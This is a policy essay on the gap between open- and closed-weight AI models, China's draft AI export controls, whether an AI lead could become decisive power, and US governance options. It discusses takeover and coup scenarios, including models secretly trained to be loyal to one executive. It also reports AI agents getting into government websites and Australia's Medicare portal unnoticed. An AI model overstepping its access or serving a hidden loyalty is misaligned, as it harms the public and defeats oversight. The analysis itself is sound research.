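Analysts usually express the gap between open and closed models as time, by finding when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is the most useful recent figure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has appeared since, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The American labs have also released stronger models, so the gap may have widened or narrowed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK institute's first public analysis of the cyber gap, in July, found it shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models, but the finding is the institute's.

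The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it once in July, about three months later. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so on half the tasks. An open-weight model can match a closed model's first success fairly soon but take much longer to match its reliability. These estimates also leave out unreleased models.

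Until open-weight models catch up with a lab's model, the lab can still turn customers away and repair its safeguards, and a government that controls the lab's exports can cut off access. After that, anyone the lab turned away can download a comparable model. If the lag stays at six to seven months, then by about mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can get through Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest test network.

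The usefulness of the delay depends on how quickly defenders can act. Six months is enough for a large software company with early access to repair most of the flaws that a new model finds. It is much too short for a hospital whose equipment is no longer updated by its manufacturer, or for an organisation that has to replace its cryptography. Early access for defenders is therefore likely to achieve more than further argument about who may buy the model, because the six months will pass regardless of how long that argument lasts.

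Governments have fewer options once a model is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Large chip clusters are one possible chokepoint, mainly for slowing the training of new models. Before publication, the obvious place to intervene is the lab, which gives the Chinese government more power over the leading open-weight models than any other government has.

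### Beijing's proposed controls

Beijing has so far not forced Chinese labs to stop publishing their models, though observers have predicted that it would since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In July 2026 Xi said that China should encourage open source, but Webster notes that in the same speech Xi called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. The same month, the commerce ministry reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Trivium China, a research firm.

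On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Companies can't export prohibited technologies and need a licence for restricted ones. The ministries cited the risk of misuse and abuse, Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Beijing added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

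AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the treatment of overseas deployment and of open source, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the cyber items. The main provisions are:

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category | Prohibited |
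| Large models trained on "important data", the next category down | Restricted |
| AI agents for defence, core government work or critical information systems | Prohibited |
| Generation of malicious code | Prohibited |
| Discovery of software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Deploying a model that contains restricted technology overseas | Covered |
| Use from abroad through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
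| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| New open-source exports of restricted technology | Simplified licensing |

Beijing's draft would control the movement of the technology but not its remote use, so a Chinese lab could keep selling its models' outputs to foreign customers. This is nearly the reverse of the American order in June, which covered foreigners' use of models that stayed in American data centres.

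The cyber items could have the widest effect, depending on how officials read them, because any strong coding model can find vulnerabilities and write malicious code. Most open-weight releases would be unaffected if the ministries mean products built for those purposes, but the draft could stop the next Kimi or GLM from leaving China if they mean any model capable of them. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV posted on 22 October that most AI technology will stay free to export, which points to the narrower reading.

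The exemption for public technology covers models that have already been released, which Beijing could not recall, but it does not clearly cover a new model, because that model is not public until the lab publishes it.

Companies must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final catalogue takes effect. According to the 22 October post, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and gained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters. If the post is right, registration already works as a form of permission, and officials can examine a model before it becomes available abroad. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November suggests that they are not using this power to stop open releases in general. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*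 (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is showing it could stop open releases, but is not doing so now.

That possibility is a problem for countries that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against an American cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski think this insurance is more vulnerable to politics than people assume. A country would keep the models it had already downloaded but might get no newer ones. Washington is also moving to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States, according to Trivium China.

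Labs may close their best models without being ordered to. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the parameters, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed while publishing smaller ones, and it can sell access through its large cloud business, so commercial motives are enough to explain the decision. The draft rules would strengthen those motives, because Alibaba could sell foreigners access to Qwen4-Max without an export licence but might need one to publish the model.

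## Whether a lead in AI can become control over other technologies

A lab that finds a flaw in a cipher gains an advantage in one field, and probably not for long. Some AI researchers fear a much larger outcome, in which whoever leads in AI also gets the best weapons, surveillance and industry, and nobody can catch up. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few developers have the most capable models.
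2. AI that does AI research widens the leader's advantage.
3. That advantage carries over quickly into weapons, surveillance, industry and other technologies.
4. Rivals and governments cannot respond in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a 13% chance, which is still high for an outcome that might be permanent.

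### How a lead could become decisive

Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that as AI gets better at attacking software, manipulating markets and directing drones, police forces and armies will need AI to protect people from it. This is tolerable while several suppliers have similar models. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But if one company's models got far ahead, no other company's models could keep them in check, and the state would depend on the company it might need protection from.

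Cotra describes two ways the company could use that position. It could sell its models to the government after secretly training them to be loyal to its chief executive, or it could keep them for itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten even the US military.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) focuses on how quickly other technologies would change. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but once AI can do their work, the research workforce can grow as fast as the supply of chips and the efficiency of models. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress in about a decade, even if growth in compute stops soon and AI does not speed up its own development. For comparison, they imagine the last century compressed into ten years. The three years of the Manhattan Project would take less than four months, and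 the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours, but governments would still deliberate at roughly their present speed. Robots and factories would later build more robots and factories, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call an industrial explosion.

A compressed century would be dangerous even if several companies and countries went through it at the same pace. Cotra's scenario also requires one of them to pull ahead of the others, so it depends on the second premise.

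### Whether AI research is widening the lead

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Together, the central estimate and this guess imply that progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

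Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR also gets a figure of only 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. The difference could mean Anthropic is pulling ahead of other developers, as the second premise predicts. METR offers two less dramatic explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

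OpenAI is running the same loop. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's own measurements in November, its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

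The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is fairly strong, but there is little public evidence that this speedup has widened anyone's lead. If the leading labs speed up together, they stay the same number of months apart.

The loop could also weaken. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks it into three steps. Better models must do more research work, that work must increase total research effort even though experiments also need chips, and the added effort must produce better models. METR's findings made him much more confident about the first step. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views about the second step, but a shortage could still slow progress later. He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating, is "far from inevitable". Even without one, he expects full automation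 of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR had much better access than either commentator, but the material Anthropic redacted includes METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### What a lead of some months amounts to

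METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If two developers improve at this rate and one is *L* months ahead, its time horizon is 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as the other's.

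| Lead | Factor | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6.5 months (about the open-weight lag in cyber tasks) | 3.5 | 7.7 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |

The factor stays the same as long as both developers improve at the same rate, but it grows if the leader speeds up first. Suppose automation makes research three times as fast, the top of Davidson's range, and the leader gets there four months before its rival. In those four months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the factor rises from 2.2 to 10. If research became ten times as fast, the factor would rise to about 2,200. The core of Cotra's argument is that the factor can grow this much while the rival stays only four months behind.

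The doubling time is a fairly solid basis for this calculation, though the time horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A 10% change in either direction would put the factor for a twelve-month lead between about 8 and 13.

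A model with ten times the time horizon doesn't give its owner ten times the power. One reason is that some tenfold increases are harder to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rival whose model has a shorter horizon can also divide a long project into smaller tasks and have people check each one, which is slower but may lead to the same result.

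Time horizons measured on benchmarks also exaggerate what models can do reliably at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of how long a task models can complete 80% of the time with data from inside two labs. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not do better than 80%. But a gap that large probably has other causes too. METR itself found that models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When it asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

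A time horizon measures what a model can do once someone has given it a task and the means to do it. To control a technology, a company also needs materials, money, legal permission, and people or machines that follow its orders.

### From better models to weapons and factories

The third premise is most convincing for problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos paper (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), illustrates this with a hypothetical search for a faster way to factor numbers. Six mathematicians paid $20,000 a month each would cost $1.44 million a year and, if they were very efficient, might produce one promising idea in that year. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the mathematicians' pay would cover 4.8 million attempts, so the search would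 be good value even if almost all of them were worthless.

The 2026 cryptography findings fit this pattern. Generous and colleagues expect it to apply to other military problems, including the design of shaped explosive charges and submarine detection. Submarine detection shows how software could undermine hardware. The first Columbia-class submarine takes eleven years to build, and the class is meant to serve until late this century. If a rival found a better way to extract a submarine's signature from existing sensor data, the navy could not redesign the fleet in time.

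Making new hardware is much slower than finding a flaw in someone else's. If a weapon takes three years to design and analyse and seven to build, test and produce, an AI that did the design and analysis instantly would still leave seven years of work. AI has predicted nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which Generous and colleagues count as more than a century of materials discovery at the earlier rate. Someone still has to make a compound and find a use for it before it changes any armour or engine.

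MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI would speed up the physical work too, first by directing human workers and later through robots. This may well be right over a decade, but it would help a company less if its lead were only a few months. If robot-run industry doubled in size every year, the same formula gives a four-month lead only a 1.26-fold advantage in size. A company would need a much longer lead in AI, or a head start in manufacturing, to turn its models into industrial dominance.

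A short lead matters most in cyber operations, code-breaking and the analysis of surveillance data, where the necessary hardware already exists. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They add that a country with such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret, so the lack of public examples is only mildly reassuring.

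### Whether governments could stop a company

A company also becomes easier to notice and stop once it needs factories, test ranges and power stations. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models in one evening. AI companies have no armies to resist governments, which can also withhold licences, seize property and arrest executives.

Cotra's secret-weapons scenario avoids some of this, because officials can't respond to a model they don't know about. But the government apparently knew about the labs' unreleased models and their cryptographic discoveries months before the public did. A company acting alone would have to conceal much more than that, from its own employees as well as from the state. Dependence on a company's models could also limit the government's response. The Pentagon spent seven months replacing Claude when comparable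 models were available from other companies. If none had been, it might have had to accept Anthropic's terms or go without a comparable model.

The objection is much weaker against a government that wants the same power for itself. A reader called Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, thought the state was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. The executive branch could then control model releases and decide whose orders the models follow. This would prevent a company from overpowering the nation, but it would concentrate the same power in a few officials.

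*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use superhuman AI to seize a country, and perhaps later the world. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on LessWrong, explains why AI might make this easier. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, but soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can delay an order. AI agents doing those jobs could be far more loyal.

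### An estimate of the risk

The most detailed recent estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay by an author who writes as nonplus. Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, carried the essay in its newsletter on 26 November. The essay gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, this implies a risk of about 12%, plus any risk they see in other circumstances.

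Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Most of the rest involve a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and in the other, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a leading AI company.

Heads of government account for most of the estimated risk, mainly because, as nonplus argues, a company's own government is an obstacle to it. Officials are likely to notice a company gaining that much power, and they could step in. A president or party leader already commands the army and police and has a legal claim to obedience. Such leaders can often obtain the best models by contract or compulsion, while a chief executive would find it much harder to obtain an army. Companies still matter to more of the risk than the 8% suggests, because a president who works with one needs its cooperation.

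These percentages are one person's judgments. They have wide ranges and come from combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the percentages because it rests on a reason that readers can assess. The ranking would change if companies could hide their best models from governments for long enough.

A larger survey supports the general concern. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over a five-year horizon for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Power centralisation was among the five most severe, and the experts gave it more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic safeguards. However, "catastrophic" could mean either authoritarian lock-in or a loss of more than $100 billion, and such a loss is far less extreme than 25 people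 controlling the future.

### What earlier technologies suggest

Another objection, based on history, is that the country that invents a technology often isn't the one that gains most from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that long-term national advantage has tended to go to countries that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies. Germany led the world in chemical research in the late nineteenth century, but the United States trained many more mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan overtook American companies in several branches of electronics, while the United States made wider use of computers. On this view, a country with slightly worse models but many more competent users could gain more from AI than the country with the best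 models.

Ding's cases took decades and depended on training large numbers of engineers. AI that does engineering work may reduce that need, and an attacker who breaks a rival's communications doesn't have to wait for its own economy to modernise. His theory is also about nations, and one company can control the models everyone uses even in a country that adopts AI widely. Open-weight models protect against this better than wide adoption alone because they spread control as well as use.

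In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that change will be slow. They separate advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads at a similar pace, rivals and governments will have years to adapt.

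The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and that none met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks. But American defence agencies started using Claude in 2024 and relied on it in a war less than two years later, which is very fast for cautious institutions with long security reviews. AI research has also sped up sooner than many specialists expected, including some at METR.

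Slow adoption elsewhere might even widen the gap between the labs and everyone else. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A lab can reorganise its research around a new model within weeks, while a ministry may take years to approve one. The lab would still need slower institutions to build its factories, buy its products and license its power plants, so the normal-technology view is a better objection to the third premise than to the second. Slow adoption offers the least protection in cyber operations, where an attacker can use a new model long before the target has updated its software.

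## The White House Accord and the other governance options

At the end of 2026, federal oversight of frontier AI in the United States consists mainly of a voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September, and a review of new models under secret rules. Both concern what models can do, and largely do not cover the investors, leases and job moves through which capability also spreads to other technologies.

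### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute, did not sign.

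It runs to two pages, one of them for signatures, and asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
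4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that managers act.

Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way, but a bank's supervisor can read the audits and, if necessary, close the bank.

The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.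 The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing.

Their reports go to the board committee. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that no public authority receives them. The committee's independence will depend on who chooses the directors. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Musk can elect most of them, while at Anthropic a trust with no financial stake elects the majority.

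It is unclear what would happen to a company that broke the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and it creates no new legal duties. The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "consequences" but did not specify any. Existing law might help a little, since the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deceptive business practices and could try the same with a broken safety promise. But the accord's promises are so general that a company could probably satisfy them with a weak audit. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

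The accord does mention possible future laws, and Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Even a weak audit could be useful, because outsiders sometimes find what a lab has missed. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which OpenAI had not noticed. But the public may see little of what an outside assessor finds, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October study showed.

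### Federal review before release

Trump created the review process with an executive order on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes how it works. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. "Trusted partners", chosen with the government's help, then get the model before the public.

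Trump's order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence requirement on two Anthropic models. Levi and colleagues expected that, even without such pressure, companies that stayed out of the review might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it builds substantial institutions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order at the time.

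By August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). VandeHei reports that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or give reasons for the decisions. If he is right, the government already has something close to a veto over releases.

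A 30-day review is a relatively small burden on a developer. A developer with a four-month lead would lose a quarter of it if its closest rival released a similar model without waiting. As written, the review covers only release, so the developer can keep using the model for its own research during the review, including research into chips or ciphers.

### Whether the rules should be secret

There are good reasons for some secrecy. Developers can train for a published test, and attackers can learn from it which abilities worry the government most. Officials can also adjust an informal process within days, while a formal federal rule usually takes a year or more. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis, and he calls its approach "smart, proactive thinking". The agency and the labs kept the cryptographic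 discoveries quiet for months while they prepared public advice.

Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify than keeping the test questions secret. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may need to withhold parts of it, but warns that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. A small lab can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers, and Congress can't sensibly turn the framework into law without seeing it.

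Secrecy also makes it hard to find out what the government has done. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in December the NSA did not say whether it had asked the labs to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials judge Anthropic's models by the same standard as models from companies they haven't blacklisted.

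The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them and can sometimes benefit from an unrepaired flaw. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a back door in it.

The government has dealt with a similar problem with software flaws. When an agency finds one, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying. In 2017 the White House published the criteria and the list of departments involved, but individual decisions stay secret. It could do the same here by publishing who decides, on what grounds, how long they have and how a developer can appeal. That would reveal very little that an attacker could use.

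### Few developers or many

Most of the alternatives would change how many organisations develop frontier AI, who supervises them, or both. A small group of developers is easier to inspect and restrain than a large one, but its members are less able to check one another, and each is more dangerous if someone captures it.

The risk of a dangerous capability escaping rises with the number of developers. If each developer has a 2% chance a year of letting a dangerous capability escape through theft or carelessness, the chance that at least one developer does so in a given year is about 6% with three developers, 18% with ten and 64% with fifty.

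Now suppose the danger is that someone uses a developer's models to seize power, and that any rival with similar models could stop them. If each developer has a 10% chance of being captured, the risk is 10% with one developer and 0.1% with three, because all three would have to be captured.

So the risk of a leaked cyberweapon or pathogen design is a reason to have few developers, and the risk of a takeover is a reason to have several. The takeover calculation is too optimistic because it is based on the developers being independent. One government could take over all the American labs at once, and several of them share investors and cloud suppliers. Adding a fourth lab with the same backers and the same government would therefore reduce the risk much less than calculated. The variety of owners and jurisdictions probably matters more than the number of labs.

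### Competition policy

Competition authorities can block mergers, make a company sell its stake in a rival, or require a cloud provider to treat competing labs equally. For example, they could have examined SpaceX's purchase of xAI, and they could set conditions on Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. This option most directly targets the money and infrastructure routes. Its advantage is that the laws already exist and officials can apply them without judging which models are dangerous.

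However, antitrust law is poorly suited to the industry's deals. Under the US merger guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it raises the concentration index by more than 100 points and leaves the market highly concentrated. The Colossus lease raises the five-lab index by about 160 points, but it is not a merger, and a court might well define the market more broadly than five labs.

Separating labs from rich companies can also weaken the labs. In its case over Google's dominance of web search, the US Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic argued that a forced sale would hurt its ability to raise money and compete, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025. The case took nearly five years from filing to a decision on remedies, far longer than any lead in AI has lasted.

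More fundamentally, competition law does nothing to restrain a dangerous model. More rivals may lower prices and reduce dependence on one supplier, but they may also increase the pressure to release models quickly. Competition policy also fails to address most of the spillover that occurs through people, since researchers can leave for a new company whether or not anyone breaks up the old one.

### Binding licences and audits

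Under a licensing system, a developer above some threshold could not train or release a model until a regulator approved it. Independent auditors would report to the regulator, which could impose fines or withdraw the licence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $10 billion for Alphabet. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

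Binding rules would give someone outside the company the right to see the audit and act on it, which the accord most lacks. OpenAI's conduct after its agent got into Australia's Medicare portal shows the need for this right. By Görgen's account, the company learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would decide, among other things, how developers report incidents.

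Leading AI companies also offered the G7 governments a share in setting common standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone can enforce the standards. That seems right, because the companies know the most about the technology but shouldn't be the final judges of their own compliance.

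Licensing can protect incumbents. If approval cost $20 million, it would add 0.2% to a $10 billion budget, but would equal well over half of what Ricursive spent on its Ripple model. A threshold could exempt small developers, but as their training methods improve, more of the dangerous models may fall below it. The regulator would also have to recruit people whom the labs can pay far more, and might come to depend on the labs to understand the technology.

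A licence controls the capability route well and could cover part of the infrastructure route if it applied to large clusters as well as models. It would not stop a licensed developer's staff or investors from moving into chips or materials, and would have no effect on a foreign lab that publishes its parameters.

### One national or allied project

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans at all mental tasks. In its fullest form, such a project would bring the leading labs' staff, models and chips under one management. A project that combined the five largest American labs at the end of 2025 would have had more than a third of the AI compute then running worldwide.

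The main arguments for this are security and restraint. Guards and engineers would have one set of models to protect, and the labs would no longer have to rush to beat each other. If the project found something dangerous, one decision could stop the work. All four spillover routes would also run through a single organisation, at least within the countries that joined.

This also makes it dangerous. If a president, a general or the project's director misused the models, no domestic rival would have anything comparable. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, tentatively concludes that centralising would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. An allied project with several governments on its board would be safer, because any of them could object. But it would be slower, and the United States would presumably contribute most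 of the chips and want most of the votes.

### Inspectors on the nuclear model

A different proposal borrows from nuclear non-proliferation and would leave several developers in place. An international body would inspect large data centres, and countries would agree not to spread the most dangerous models. The 1968 non-proliferation treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the others accepted inspections. It has worked better than many people expected, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

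Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of tracking a scarce material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. In AI, the closest equivalent is chips. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running at peak speed would need more than three years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition, so inspectors could fail to find a cluster that small without missing a frontier training run.

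Inspection would give far less control over a finished model. A compressed copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspection would therefore cover training infrastructure but miss most other ways capability spreads.

Countries would also have to agree, which they failed to do over nuclear technology in 1946. The United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities, but it would have kept its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. China might object in the same way to an AI inspection system that preserved an American lead. The United States is not currently offering such a system. At a summit in India in February 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI in favour of national "AI sovereignty", according to the White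 House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system that depends less on trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from taking a decisive lead in AI. It would begin with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, and might go as far as attacking data centres. Because every side knows this, none should try to dominate. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

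The plan also includes non-proliferation. Governments would track advanced chips, prevent chip smuggling, and help labs protect their models' parameters from theft, to keep both from terrorists and hostile states. These measures cover the infrastructure route and part of the capability route, and they would be useful even if the theory of deterrence were wrong.

Deterrence has the advantage of needing no treaty and no inspectors in Beijing or Washington. It also gives countries a reason not to start a national project, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke sabotage.

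The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but a country worried about a rival's AI would have to act before the rival had finished, relying on intelligence about software. It might attack a harmless project or overlook the important one, especially if the best models are unreleased and the work is spread over many data centres. Attacking a data centre could also start a conventional war. Deterrence between states also does not protect against a company or government that uses AI against people in its own country, which is how many of the routes to extreme power in the previous section would begin.

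### Public compute and a research commons

Governments can also pay for chips and let universities, small companies and public bodies use them. California's AI law set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, and the EU wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. A research commons would add shared data, tools and models.

Biology is an example of what this can achieve, since OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on published protein tools, many from universities and nonprofits. Other researchers can use the same tools to check the companies' results. Public compute would also give scientists somewhere other than a frontier lab to do ambitious work, so it is one of the few options that affect the people route. It also affects infrastructure, although the chips for a public cluster would still have to come from Nvidia or one of a few competitors.

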